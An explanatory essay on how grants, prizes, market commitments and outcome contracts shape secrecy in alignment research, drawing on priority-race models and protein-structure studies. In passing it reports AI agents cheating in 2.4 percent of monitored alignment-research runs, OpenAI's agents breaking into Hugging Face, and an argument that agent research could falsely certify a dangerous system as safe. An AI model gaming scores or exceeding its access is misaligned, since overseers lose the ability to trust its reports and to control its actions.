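# How funding mechanisms for alignment research shape openness and secrecy

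## The four funding mechanisms and the reasons researchers withhold results

Alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Researchers do this work at universities, at nonprofit institutes and inside the companies that build the most capable systems. Philanthropic funders, governments and those same companies pay for it. Most of the problems are too large for one paper, so researchers finish the work in pieces and have to decide whether to publish each piece or withhold it until the rest is done. The way the funder pays can influence that decision.

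Such a piece is an interim result, a finding that others could use or build on before anyone has solved the larger problem. Suppose a team wants to build a reliable lie detector for language models. After a year it has a classifier that reads a model's internal activity and catches most lies in small models but few in large ones. It has also labelled several thousand conversations by hand as honest or deceptive, and spent three months on an approach that failed completely. The team does not yet have a reliable lie detector, but another group could use the classifier and the dataset, and could avoid repeating the failed approach.

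If the team keeps all this private, other groups may repeat its work, and its mistakes are less likely to be found. The time lost to the dead end is the easiest to count. If five groups each spend three months on the same failed approach because the first never mentioned it, the field uses fifteen months of group time to learn what it could have learned in three. Another group also has to rebuild the dataset. Errors are harder to see. Perhaps the labellers marked every hedged answer as deceptive, so the classifier learned to detect hedging instead of deception. An outsider might notice this in an afternoon, but only with access to the data. Someone at another institution might also see immediately why the classifier breaks down on large models, but they have never heard of it.

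### How the mechanisms differ

Funders can pay for alignment research in four broad ways: grants, prizes, advance market commitments (AMCs) and outcome-contingent contracts. Prizes come in two kinds that differ enough to need separate rows.

| Mechanism | When the money arrives | Who receives it | What the funder needs to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Before the work, often in instalments | A team the funder has chosen | A convincing plan and track record |
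| Inducement prize | After someone meets a target announced in advance | Whoever meets the target, usually the first to do so | Proof that the entry meets the target |
| Retroactive prize | After the work, with no target beforehand | Whoever the judges select | Finished work that the judges think valuable |
| AMC | As buyers take up a finished product | Any supplier that qualifies | A product that meets the specification, and sales |
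| Outcome-contingent contract | Once someone has measured the result | The team named in the contract | A score on an agreed measure |

To fund a lie detector, a grantmaker would read the team's proposal and pay two years of salaries, accepting that the money is lost if nothing works. A funder running an inducement prize would offer, say, $5 million for the first detector to catch 95 percent of lies in a hidden test with no more than 1 percent false alarms, then wait for teams to enter. For a retroactive prize, judges would review several years of deception research and reward whatever had turned out to matter, which could well be the hand-labelled dataset.

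Under an AMC, donors bind themselves to buy any detector that meets a written specification, or to subsidise AI companies' purchases of it. Several suppliers can qualify. If the donors only subsidise purchases, a detector that no company wants to run earns its maker nothing, even if it meets the specification. In an outcome-contingent contract, the funder picks one team, as a grantmaker does, but pays according to measured results. For example, it might pay a fixed sum for each percentage point by which the team cuts the rate of undetected lies on an agreed test.

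Economists call money that arrives before any result push funding, and money that arrives only once a result exists pull funding. The two differ in who carries the risk of failure. If a project costs $1 million and has a one in four chance of success, a grantmaker who backs four such projects spends $4 million for one expected success. A pull funder pays nothing for failures, but has to offer at least $4 million per success for a team to break even, assuming the team has no rivals and cares only about its average return. The funder's expected cost per success is the same, but the team now carries the risk and has to find $1 million up front, from an employer or from investors who may have their own views about publication.

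Plain grants are at the push end of the spectrum, and inducement prizes and AMCs are at the pull end. Real arrangements often combine the two. A grant has some pull if the second instalment depends on reaching a milestone, and a contract has some push if it includes a payment on signing. Retroactive prizes count as pull funding because the result comes first, but they can influence only researchers who expected them when choosing what to work on. Alignment funders have so far relied mostly on grants, including those from the UK government's Alignment Project, with occasional prizes. AMCs and outcome-contingent contracts for alignment exist mainly as proposals.

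### Four motives for withholding

Suppose the team with the labelled conversations says nothing about them for a year. An outsider cannot tell why.

A team may withhold a dataset to protect its lead. Scientists give credit for a discovery to whoever makes it public first, and a rival with the dataset might build a working detector sooner. Whether sharing still benefits the team depends on how the rewards are divided between the early and late stages of a problem, which the theory of priority races studies. This reason for withholding ends once the team or someone else has finished the detector.

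It may be protecting a business. A company could sell a working detector or build it into its own products. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a charitable fund but kept its safety work outside it. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that research on safety and on interpretability (how models work internally) has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value", and so belongs inside the company. Anthropic publishes a good deal of its safety research, but because it also sees commercial value in that research, it has a reason to withhold some of it, and that reason can outlast any race for credit.

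A research group may withhold results because a contract requires it to. Employment agreements, data licences and terms of access to unreleased models can all forbid publication, even if the researchers would prefer to publish. These restrictions may apply regardless of who pays the researchers' salaries. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, OpenAI brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. A philanthropic grant of $36 million supports Redwood, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. An investigator in that position still depends on the company for access, and the company can attach conditions to that access without involving the grantmaker.

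Or it may be trying to avoid harm, because several thousand examples of successful deception could help someone train a more deceptive model. That makes the dataset an information hazard, meaning true information that is dangerous to spread.

These motives mix. Concern about misuse sounds better than the others, so a team guarding its lead can cite it, and may sincerely believe it. Funders still have reason to care which motive is at work, because money affects each differently. Larger rewards for early results can outweigh the fear of helping a rival. They will do little when withholding the results protects a product worth many times the grant, and they cannot release anyone from an agreement with a third party. If publication really would do damage, a funder who rewards it is helping to cause that damage. Results may also go unpublished because nobody found the time to write them up, which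 is probably common with failed approaches.

### Disclosure to the funder and disclosure to the field

Researchers who withhold results from the public may still discuss them freely with their funders. Grantees file progress reports and have to explain their failures when they ask for a renewal. A funder who says that its grantees "share their results" could therefore mean that they publish them or only that they report them to the funder.

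Coefficient Giving, the large philanthropic grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, counts this private knowledge among its strengths. In a recruitment post from May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of its staff cites "special funder access to private information about grantees and grantee impacts". This access offsets part of the harm from secrecy, because a grantmaker who has seen one team fail at an approach can reject the next proposal to try it, though the applicant may not learn why.

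Other funders may not learn even that. In the comments on the post, a reader asked about organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund also supports and that seemed to have room for more money. The staff member answered that in some cases "specific information" had made Coefficient Giving pessimistic, and wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have made the same grants. Another reader said it would be useful to share some of this information with the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If two funders with similar aims share so little about grantees, researchers outside both are unlikely to hear it.

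None of the mechanisms in the table includes publication in its definition. Each requires evidence, which goes to whoever pays. A team could win an inducement prize by demonstrating its detector to judges privately. A seller under an AMC can show customers that its product works without revealing how. Retroactive prizes come closest to rewarding openness automatically, because judges need to know about work to honour it, though a nominee could still send it to them privately. Otherwise, publication depends on terms the funder adds or on reasons the researcher already had to publish.

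Funders can also withhold information. Anthropic is setting up its fund as a limited liability company that it owns outright. A nonprofit foundation must by law spend some of its assets every year and publish its tax filings. But with Anthropic's structure "transparency is voluntary", the nonprofit scholar Sarah Wolfolds said in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Anthropic has said it will report on the fund's activities.

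### The money expected from the AI companies

The choice between mechanisms has become more pressing because funding may soon grow a great deal. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected in September 2026 that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. According to Stan, Berger presented this as a modelled projection, conditional on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing on the stock market. The figure covers every cause, and alignment's share is unknown. Even 2.5 percent, though, would match the roughly $1 billion in AI grants that Coefficient Giving expected to move during 2026 from Good Ventures, its main funding partner.

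One of the two listings had happened by early December 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, in an offering that raised about $93.5 billion, as Anthropic (2026) announced the next day. Nearly all of that went to the company. Existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion of stock, so most of the charitable money is still in unsold shares.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and the company has matched early employees' donations at three to one, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). Including the new fund, which is to hold 5 percent of the shares, Anthropic puts the total for public benefit at roughly a fifth of the company. At the $1.5 trillion valuation given in KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, that is worth about $300 billion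 on paper. The fund would hold $75 billion of this, less than the $100 billion in reports from before the listing, which assumed a $2 trillion valuation.

It is much less clear how much of this money will reach alignment researchers outside the company. Anthropic's example of what the fund could support was help for workers displaced by AI. The founders and staff are a likelier source of money for alignment research, since many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that favours AI safety as a cause. Their giving will rise and fall with Anthropic's share price, which makes it an awkward source of funding for independent research on Anthropic's products.

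OpenAI has not gone public. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 IPO, citing safety and calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public", in an interview described by Garfinkle (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. The latest report, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), points to the first half of 2027 and attributes the company's lower target valuation of $1.25 trillion to weak investor interest. Berger's $40 billion therefore still depends on an IPO that has already been delayed once.

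The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns about 26 percent of it, said in March 2026 that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. This is an early part of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) lists model safety as one of three initial areas within AI resilience, covering independent testing, industry standards and foundational research. Taylor, who chairs the foundation's board, promised open datasets in the health programme but set no publication terms for the safety work. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (Beaty, 2026) notes that the $25 billion has no time frame and that the nonprofit gave out only $7.6 million in grants in 2024. The foundation will therefore have to build most of its grantmaking from scratch.

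People who can evaluate grants are already scarce. Coefficient Giving says in a recruitment post that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At those rates, distributing another $1 billion a year would take between ten and thirty-three more hires. The organisation says it routinely hires fewer people than it planned. It also closed one open call for proposals because staff were busy finding founders for new projects.

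Anyone writing a recruitment post has reason to emphasize the shortage, and one reader was not convinced. This reader, who had sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five established organisations that could each use another $10 million, and noted that the fund's temporary evaluators allocate millions after a month or two of study. The staff member replied that some such groups were waiting for review, that further funding for others fell below the bar, and that creating new organisations takes far more time than answering applications. They can both be right, because giving more to well-known groups is quick, and the shortage matters when a funder wants to support people it does not yet know.

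Pull funding appeals to donors in this position because they no longer have to guess which applicants will succeed. But someone still has to write a target that captures what the donor wants and test the entries against it, which for alignment may be as hard as judging proposals. A donor short of staff will also be tempted to check only the finished product. Unless the rules also ask for the datasets and failed approaches that led to it, entrants can collect the money and keep those to themselves.

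## When a race for credit rewards sharing

Funders can influence the wish to protect a lead more directly than any other motive for withholding a result, because they help decide the reward for each stage of a problem. The wish arises from the priority rule, the convention of crediting whoever publishes first. A team that publishes a week later gets little or nothing. The philosopher Michael Strevens defended the rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), arguing that it allocates effort efficiently where a second success adds little to the first. A second lie detector that works no better than the first would be an example.

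Scholars disagree about whether the priority rule also makes scientists secretive. The sociologist Robert Merton described a norm that findings belong to the scientific community and discoverers keep only the recognition. He also told how Galileo announced an observation of Saturn in 1610 as an anagram, which established his priority without giving rivals the idea. Heesen (2017) recounts both in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, and quotes the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David on the "immediate tension" between full disclosure and the urge to win priority races. Strevens went further in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* (2017), calling the priority rule a "powerful disincentive" to share before the race is over. On this view, all scientists would gain from a contract that obliged everyone to share, but without one, each does better by not sharing.

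The history of the laser gives some support both for and against publishing early. In 1958 Schawlow and Townes had worked out how a laser would function but had not built one. They published the idea and applied for a patent. This helped them when a rival, Gould, filed a similar application months later and lost to their earlier claim. But the publication also set off a race among American laboratories, and a competitor, Maiman, built the first working laser in 1960. Boyer (2013) used the case in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?* to ask whether a selfish scientist should publish an interim result. In Boyer's model of two equally able scientists, they should publish if every step is equally hard and earns equal credit. Heesen reached a similar conclusion for any number of scientists with different abilities.

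Much of the disagreement stems from different assumptions about when researchers earn credit. Strevens considers races in which all the credit comes at the end, whereas Boyer and Heesen assume that each stage yields a publishable result that earns its own credit.

### The two-stage project

*Re-incentivizing Discovery* (Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) models how much early credit is enough to encourage sharing. A project consists of stages, and a team must know the solution to one stage before it can start the next. Each stage carries a fixed reward for the first team to publish its solution. A team that solves a stage can publish at once, which lets every rival move on too, or keep the solution secret and start the next stage alone. Teams cannot see their rivals' unpublished progress, care only about rewards, and never drop out.

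The time a team needs to finish a stage follows an exponential distribution, so its chance of finishing it next week is the same however long it has already worked. This also makes races easy to calculate, because each team's chance of finishing first is proportional to its speed. A team that works twice as fast as its only rival wins two times in three.

The simplest example has two equal teams and two stages. Suppose the first stage is building a labelled dataset of honest and deceptive conversations, and the second is training a lie detector on it. Either team alone would need six months on average for the dataset and another twelve for the detector. Let R1 be the reward for publishing the dataset first, and R2 the reward for the detector.

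If both teams share, each wins each stage half the time and expects (R1 + R2)/2. Now suppose that Team A withholds while Team B still shares. There are three ways this can go:

- B finishes the dataset first, with probability 1/2, and publishes it. A then has an even chance at the detector, worth R2/2.
- A finishes the dataset first and completes the detector before B has a dataset. A collects R1 + R2. The probability is 1/2 × 1/3, because B is on the easier stage and is twice as likely to finish next.
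- A finishes the dataset first, but B completes its own before A has a detector. B publishes and takes R1, and the teams race evenly for the detector. This has probability 1/2 × 2/3 and leaves A with R2/2 on average.

A's expected reward from not sharing is R2/4 + (R1 + R2)/6 + R2/6, or (2R1 + 7R2)/12. The expected reward from sharing is (R1 + R2)/2, which is larger when 4R1 is greater than R2.

The factor of four is easiest to understand when A has the dataset and B does not. If A publishes, it gets R1 and has an even chance at the detector. If A withholds the dataset, its chance at the detector rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but B has a two-thirds chance of taking the credit for the dataset. On average, A therefore gives up two-thirds of R1 to gain one-sixth of R2.

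Suppose a funder has 100 to divide between the stages. Team A can then expect the following:

| Dataset / detector | Both share | Only A withholds | Only B withholds | Both withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 100 | 50 | 58.3 | 41.7 | 50 |
| 20 / 80 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 / 70 | 50 | 45.8 | 54.2 | 50 |

With everything on the detector, A does 8.3 better by withholding, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both withhold. Each still expects 50, but the detector takes 11 months on average instead of 9. At a 20/80 split, neither choice has an advantage. At 30/70, a team does 4.2 worse by withholding, and if only its rival withholds, the team that shares gains.

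The 0/100 row is close to the race that Strevens describes, except that the teams in the table always divide 100 between them, so secrecy harms only the people waiting for a detector. Strevens, however, allows for projects that nobody ever completes. Sharing then raises the chance that there is any credit to divide, which is why all the scientists would benefit from a contract. Heesen concedes that this is more realistic, but leaves open what happens when a project can fail and interim results also earn credit.

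The two accounts also predict complaints from different people. If secrecy breaks a contract among competitors, a secretive team's direct rivals should object most. In Heesen's account, those rivals benefit, as A does from B's secrecy in the 30/70 row. The objections should instead come from scientists on neighbouring problems who are waiting for the result. Heesen suggests checking who complains.

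### The sharing condition

The same comparison works for any chain of stages. Take a team that has solved an earlier stage u, has told nobody, and is now working on a later stage v. Write *a* for its ability and *b* for the combined ability of its rivals, and let s measure how easy a stage is, so that a team's speed on a stage is its ability times s. During each month of silence, the team risks losing the reward for u:

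expected loss = b × s(u) × R(u)

It may also solve v in that month. It would then win v for certain, when in an open race its rivals would have taken it with probability b/(a + b):

expected gain = a × s(v) × R(v) × b/(a + b)

The rivals' ability b appears in both expressions and cancels. The loss is at least as large as the gain when

R(u) × s(u) ≥ α × R(v) × s(v), where α = a/(a + b).

An easier stage takes less time, so R × s measures the reward per month of expected work. The sharing condition requires this rate to be at least α times as high for an earlier stage as for any later one. Here α is the largest share of total ability held by any one team, because that team has the most to gain from silence. Banerjee and colleagues prove that if the condition holds for every pair of stages, no team can gain by withholding as long as the others share.

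For two equal teams, α is one half, and the formula reduces to the earlier rule that 4R1 must exceed R2. Boyer found thresholds that fit the same formula. When two equal scientists face two equally hard steps, withholding is the better strategy once the second step's reward is about twice the first's. If the rewards are equal, withholding is better once the second step is about twice as easy as the first.

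An example from Heesen shows why the ablest team needs the most persuasion to share. One scientist works three times as fast as the other, and each of two equally hard stages is worth 16 units of credit. Withholding results would lower the slower scientist's expected credit from 8 to 5.75, but the faster scientist's only from 24 to 23.25.

Since α can never exceed one, a funder who pays for each stage in proportion to its expected duration satisfies the condition whichever teams compete. In the two-stage project, that means paying 33 for the dataset and 67 for the detector. Heesen assumes at least this much credit for early stages and gets the stronger result that universal sharing is the only stable outcome. Under the looser condition, with three or more teams, Banerjee and colleagues could not rule out other stable outcomes in which teams stay silent because everyone else does. They show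 that a group of teams can remove that possibility by committing in advance to share, if the rewards are high enough for the size of the group. They compare this to the Polymath project, in which a core group of mathematicians agreed to work on open problems publicly online and others then joined.

Persuading teams to share results openly takes larger rewards when they can share privately with each other. If nine of ten equal teams exchange results among themselves and hide them from the tenth, they act as one team with 90 percent of the total ability. Rewards that would persuade each of the nine separately may be too small to persuade the group. A consortium of AI companies that pooled its safety results internally would have the same advantage over a university group outside it.

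The proportional rule also requires the funder to estimate how hard each stage is. The rule works if those estimates are off by a fraction of no more than (1 − α)/(1 + α), but may fail if the error is larger. The table applies both formulas to the two-stage project.

| Ablest team's share of total ability | Least the dataset must earn, out of 100 | Tolerable error in estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
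| 10 percent (ten equal teams) | 4.8 | 82 percent |
| 50 percent (two equal teams) | 20 | 33 percent |
| 90 percent | 31 | 5 percent |

A badly designed reward can still encourage sharing if a field has many similar teams, but if one team dominates, the funder has to estimate almost exactly how difficult the research will be before anyone has done it.

No value of α helps if the early result earns no credit. Strevens's argument still applies here, because raw data, experimental details and failed approaches often earn none. The team from the first section that spent three months on a dead end has an R1 of zero for that work. Heesen accepts this limitation and cites surveys in which scientists were much less willing to share material too small or detailed to publish. The proposed remedy is to give credit for such material.

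### When AI agents do the research

Ability in this model means speed, which a team can now buy by running AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, ran each for about half an hour on a single chip and received scores on several public benchmarks. A separate monitor checked their code before every run.

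For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Together they covered seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents needed 6.4 hours on average to do so.

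That comparison makes the agents look better than they were. Unlike the humans, they could revise their methods after each score, and the winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead is luck. Monitoring also caught cheating in 2.4 percent of the agents' runs, which Chen and colleagues excluded. Even so, the agents cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. In an earlier experiment with nine agents working in parallel, Anthropic estimated the cost at $22 per agent-hour, including training runs. One hour of a researcher's pay therefore buys roughly 7 to 37 agent-hours. It is much less certain how much research an agent does in an hour, but a group with a large budget can buy a great many agent-hours.

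Suppose ten equal teams are working on the lie detector, and the funder allots 10 percent of the reward to the dataset and 90 percent to the finished detector. The dataset's share is comfortably above the 4.8 percent needed to make sharing worthwhile. Then one team buys enough agents to work nine times as fast as before. It now has half of the field's total ability, which raises the share needed to 20 percent, so the team does better by keeping its dataset private even though the funder has changed nothing. A 10/90 split stops working as soon as any team has more than about 22 percent of the total ability.

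Agents can discourage sharing even if every team has them. They work best where a benchmark can score each attempt, so they help more with training a detector than with deciding which conversations are truly deceptive. Suppose agents cut the detector stage from twelve months to three for both teams in the two-stage project, while the dataset still takes six. The detector now earns far more credit per month of work, and the sharing condition requires R1 to be at least as large as R2. A 30/70 split, which was previously enough to support sharing, would now lead both teams to hide their datasets.

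Anthropic's release of the software that runs the agents works against concentration, because α stays the same if every group speeds up by the same factor. But groups still differ in how much computing they can afford and in which models they can study. In one part of the project, a weaker Claude model devised alignment training for an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, its best method had closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 percent for the released model. No outside team could compete on that work, so Anthropic was in no danger of losing the credit and the priority rule gave it no reason to publish quickly.

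Benchmark scores are not a direct measure of ability. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that research by AI agents could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents are not attempting sabotage. Chen and colleagues chose faults that benchmarks can already measure, and contrast these with problems where an agent's errors might go unnoticed because human judgement is flawed. On such problems, a team with thousands of agents may produce results faster without reaching a solution any sooner.

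Chen and colleagues' software posts all of its agents' results and code to a common forum and ranks the results on a leaderboard, so each agent can build on the others' work. No agent competes for separate credit. A company can therefore have almost perfect openness among its own agents while the forum remains closed to everyone else.

### What secrecy costs in time

When teams share every stage, they all work on the current stage at once. If *n* equal teams face *m* stages that would each take one team a month, the project takes *m/n* months on average. When they all withhold, each team has to complete every stage alone, and the project ends when the luckiest team finishes. Banerjee and colleagues show that for long projects this time grows in proportion to *m*, so extra teams help very little. With ten teams and thirty one-month stages, the project takes 3 months on average with sharing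 and about 22 with secrecy.

The loss is greatest when ability is spread evenly. A team with 90 percent of the ability would need only 11 percent longer alone than all the teams working together, so the team that is hardest to persuade is also the one whose refusal to share delays the project least. But the model measures only time, and leaves out the mislabelled conversations that an outsider might have spotted and the other projects that could have used the dataset.

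Sharing can also waste effort when stages do not have to be done in order. Suppose ten specialists face ten independent problems, and each would need a month for the problem in their own specialty and nine months for any other. Rewards that make sharing worthwhile can also draw everyone to the same problem at the same time, which Banerjee and colleagues call herding. The group then needs 5 months on average to solve all ten problems, whereas specialists who each worked on their own problem would take just under 3. This loss disappears when teams differ only in overall speed. Alignment research has many parallel problems and many specialists, so a funder who sets rewards stage by stage should watch for herding.

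### If nobody knows whether the first stage is possible

The sharing condition assumes that everyone knows the stages and how hard they are, but alignment researchers often do not know whether a stage has a solution. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms in this position. Work on the first stage costs money, and either firm can quit at any time. Each month without success makes both firms more doubtful that the stage is possible.

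In the model's only symmetric equilibrium, a firm that solves the first stage early discloses its solution. A firm that solves it later keeps the solution secret, and one that still has not solved it after a certain time gives up. A firm that succeeds late keeps its solution secret because its rival is about to quit, and a short silence may leave the firm with no competition for the second stage. Disclosure would show the rival that the first stage can be solved and also give it the solution.

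This happens even though Song and Zhao assume that the first stage has a higher reward per month of expected work than the second, which would be enough for sharing in the earlier model. Part of the difference comes from their rule that two firms that have both solved the first stage split its reward, so a firm that waits does not risk losing all of it. But the mechanism is plausible for lie detection. If most groups have concluded that no dataset of this kind can work, a group that builds one has an unusually strong reason to say nothing, just when the news would be most useful to others.

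### If teams can predict when they will finish

Assuming that completion times are exponentially distributed makes the mathematics manageable. The assumption has some support from studies Heesen cites, in which the output of inventors and scientists fits the pattern it implies. But those studies count patents and papers, and do not measure how long a particular team takes to finish a particular stage.

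Banerjee and colleagues expect their results to hold under many other distributions. In their model, a team treats its rivals as if they were just starting, but real rivals may be close to finishing, which would make waiting riskier and sharing more attractive. Secrecy is safer when a team knows its rivals are far from finishing. Suppose a team with a finished dataset knows that training the detector will take four weeks, and that its only rival began labelling last month and needs at least three more months. The team can withhold the dataset at almost no risk, whatever the reward for sharing it. Such secrecy is most likely towards the end of a project, when the remaining work is routine.

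The model also gives the runner-up nothing. In practice a second team usually gets some credit, so the extra reward for being first (the priority premium) is smaller than the whole reward. If the premium is the same fraction of the reward at every stage, less is at stake but the threshold for sharing doesn't change.

### If teams can stay out

The teams described so far could not quit when the next stage looked unprofitable. In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) modeled scientists who can decide at each stage whether to take part, and found that sharing can then slow a project.

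Bergstrom and colleagues give an example in which two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, are trying to learn how a bacterium moved from songbirds to poultry. Daniela has 10 units of research capacity and Elton has 6. The two stages of the problem are equally hard and are worth 60 and 30, and starting the second costs each researcher 6. If they publish the first stage as soon as either solves it, Elton weighs his chance of winning the second stage against its cost, expects a loss and drops out, leaving Daniela to finish alone. If they can publish only the complete solution, the whole 90 is still at stake and both stay until the end. In this example, the calculated social benefit is 55.28 without early publication and 51.03 with it.

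The example shows that sharing can slow research, but the difference is small. The full solution takes 2.31 units of time on average without early publication and 2.44 with it. Elton's expected loss from the second stage is less than 0.4. If starting that stage cost 5 instead of 6, he would stay, and the solution would take an average of 1.88 with sharing. A funder who wanted both openness and competition could therefore pay a small part of Elton's starting costs. Some experimental evidence is consistent with the objection, since Boudreau and Lakhani found higher participation in a programming contest without disclosure.

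In alignment, the effect is most likely where a later stage needs expensive equipment. Once a good dataset is public, a university group may turn to something else because it thinks it cannot beat a company at training the detector. That may be the right choice for the group, and sometimes for the field.

Another difficulty appears in *Award Structure in Collaborative Contests* (Siderius and Mostagir, 2019), which describes preliminary results for a two-stage race where each period of work has a cost. If the only reward comes at the end, nobody publishes their first-stage results. If each stage has a reward, one possible outcome is that everyone publishes those results immediately and nobody works on the second stage. A funder with a fixed budget can therefore put too much of it on the first stage, the dataset.

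In another outcome, teams publish the first stage only at intervals. If every team expects its rivals to publish nothing before Thursday, a team that solves the stage on Monday risks less by waiting. The same rewards can sustain intervals of several different lengths. Two fields with identical funding could therefore differ in openness because researchers in each expect different behaviour from their rivals.

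### If an early result improves with time

A dataset or classifier may also improve while its makers hold on to it. *Researchers' Dilemma*, by Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, models researchers who make breakthroughs privately and decide how long to let them mature. Waiting raises the value of the result, but a rival may publish first, so the race pushes researchers to publish sooner and lowers the quality of research. When researchers differ in ability, the more efficient ones let their ideas mature for longer.

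Some delays make a dataset more reliable. A team that spends two extra months checking its labels might discover that it had marked hedged answers as deceptive, and could correct the mistake before other groups built on it. An outsider with access to the data might have found the error sooner, so the case for waiting is strongest when the checks depend on something only the team has, such as the labellers' notes. A large reward for releasing the first dataset would make the team less willing to run those checks. A funder could reduce this problem by tying the payment to a basic test of quality, such as having a second group relabel a sample of the conversations.

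## How much being first is worth, and how often scientists withhold

How much a team risks by helping a rival depends on the size of the priority premium. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured it in structural biology, where teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Two teams studying the same protein are looking for the same answer, so it is clear which one finished first. In most fields it is less clear, and teams that lose a race often abandon the project and leave no record of it.

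### Finding races in the Protein Data Bank

Nearly all journals require researchers to upload their structures to the Protein Data Bank, a public repository, before publishing a paper. The data bank keeps each structure confidential until publication, usually for two to six months, and releases it after a year if no paper has been published. Hill and Stein could therefore see finished projects that never reached a journal. They could also tell that two teams had worked independently when the second team deposited its structure before the first team's became public, because the second team had finished without seeing the first team's result.

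Between 1999 and 2017 they found 1,611 such races, involving about 5 percent of all projects. In one, Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, solved the same enzyme complex. Leiden had collected its data seven months before Irvine, but Irvine deposited its structure a week earlier, in March 2013. Irvine's structure also became public two months before Leiden's. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years. Leiden's paper appeared in the less prominent *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

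The average loser did slightly better than Leiden. About 88 percent of winning projects led to a publication, and the rate for losing projects was only 2.6 percentage points lower. Losing papers were about 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. They also received 21 percent fewer citations over five years, so the winner got about 56 percent of the pair's citations.

Team quality seems to explain little of the citation gap between winners and losers. Winners came somewhat more often from the top 50 universities, but the two sides' data were almost equally good, and the estimates barely changed when Hill and Stein adjusted for the teams' experience, location and past output. Most of the penalty seems to come from which journal publishes each paper. When both papers reached ranked journals, the loser received 16 percent fewer citations, but only 4 percent fewer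 after Hill and Stein adjusted for the journal.

Reputation mattered more than finishing first. When a well-known laboratory beat a little-known one, it received 65 percent of their combined citations, but a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 percent. Finishing first instead of second added about 11 percentage points to either laboratory's share, and being well known added about 19.

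A young scientist who loses a race can also lose more than citations to a single paper. Over the five years after the race, scientists on losing teams received 20 percent fewer citations to their other work. Those who had first published no more than seven years before the race received 34 percent fewer.

In all these races, both teams had finished before either result came out. A team that shares an interim result runs a different risk, that a rival will publish the final result while the team is still working on it. Hill and Stein also examined teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's appeared. These teams had a larger citation gap, 28 percent, and took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that lost later in the process. They spent some of that time adding structures or studying what the protein does, and some teams used the winner's structure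 to help solve their own. The true loss may be greater, because teams that gave up at this stage are not in the data.

### Contested structures and quality

A large premium for being first could at least make scientists work faster. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) tested whether it also makes them careless. For 20,434 newly solved protein structures, they predicted how many citations each would attract, using only facts known beforehand, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers about the protein. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60 percent more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished them more than two months sooner, and the structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on a quality index that includes how sharply the experiment resolved the protein.

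To check whether important proteins are just harder to solve, Hill and Stein compared other scientists with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission was to solve a wide variety of proteins. These groups published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists, so they had much less reason to care about priority. If difficulty were the only cause, quality would decline equally in both groups as proteins became more important, but it declined about two and a half times as steeply among the other scientists. For the least promising proteins, where few rivals were likely, the two groups did equally good work.

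The structural-genomics groups still showed about 40 percent of the decline that the others showed, so racing probably does not explain all of it. They also chose smaller and simpler proteins, although adjusting for size changed little. In a survey experiment that supports the main finding, Hill and Stein described projects to researchers in several fields and randomly varied how competitive the projects sounded. Researchers who expected more competition planned to work faster and run fewer quality checks.

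Later teams repaired most of the poor structures, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment, which cost around $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate that such repairs have cost a total of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971.

At every level of importance, the structural-genomics groups also deposited their data sooner after collecting it, by more than a year on average. They were not racing, and they deposited without waiting to write a paper. Competition had made the other scientists hurry to publish while keeping their data private. A funder who wants the labelled conversations from the lie-detector project may therefore do better to pay for the dataset itself than to offer a larger reward for the first paper about it.

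### Fear of losing the race

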